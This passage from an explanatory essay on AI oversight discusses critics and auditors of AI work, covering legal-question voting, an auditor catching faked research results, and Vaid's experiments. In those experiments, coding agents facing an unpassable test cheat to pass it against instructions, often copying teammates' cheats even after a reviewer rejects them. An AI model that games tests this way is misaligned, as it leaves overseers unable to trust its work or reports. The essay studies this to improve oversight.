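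Oversight often involves questions with no hidden test, such as whether a plan is wise or a summary is fair. Law is an intermediate case, because the questions have accepted answers but nobody can check an answer by running it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If the answers were programs, someone could run all 15 and keep one that worked. Without such a test, people may have no good way to pick out the right answer, even though it is usually among the 15.

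Critics can still help with questions that are only partly checkable. Dong also tested them on reports of scientific results. A program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 reports that were inconsistent with their data files or run logs. It flagged none of the 25 reports whose false results matched across the report, data files and logs. A model auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21 of them. The sample is small and Dong constructed the faults, but the model caught problems that the tracing program could not.

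The same research shows that false alarms are hard to count without a reliable standard. When Dong read the auditor's objections to supposedly sound reports and data, some described real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. A critic that finds defects its testers missed could therefore look worse than it is, because those findings would be counted as false alarms.

### What happens after a critic objects

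If other agents build on faulty work, the fault can do damage before anyone corrects it. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code. Once an agent had repaired the mistake, later requests did as well as if it had never happened. A critic therefore helps most if it gives its verdict before the next piece of work begins.

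Even a prompt and correct rejection may not stop other agents from cheating. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions were to report any task they couldn't complete and not to cheat to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 submissions that cheated. A different agent then saw each submission with the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of these 172 agents (34%) cheated too.

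It is unclear whether the rejected examples raised cheating a great deal or hardly at all, because the experiment, as Vaid describes it, had no comparison group of agents that saw no cheat. In other experiments, cheating rates differed widely even when agents saw an empty record of their teammates' work. In those conditions 4 of 68 agents cheated, but 33% cheated in the first round in teams whose instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

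Vaid's comparisons of different labels are more informative. When the shared record marked a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When an extra line showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still did. An honest agent's warning worked better if it came before the cheat was marked as accepted. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% when the record already marked it as accepted.

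These experiments mostly used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The rejected code also stayed visible to the other agents, which a firm could easily change. Vaid suggests testing whether removing it would stop the spread. Until someone tests this, a critic's success at rejecting bad work is weak evidence that the work has done no harm, at least where agents can read one another's failed attempts.
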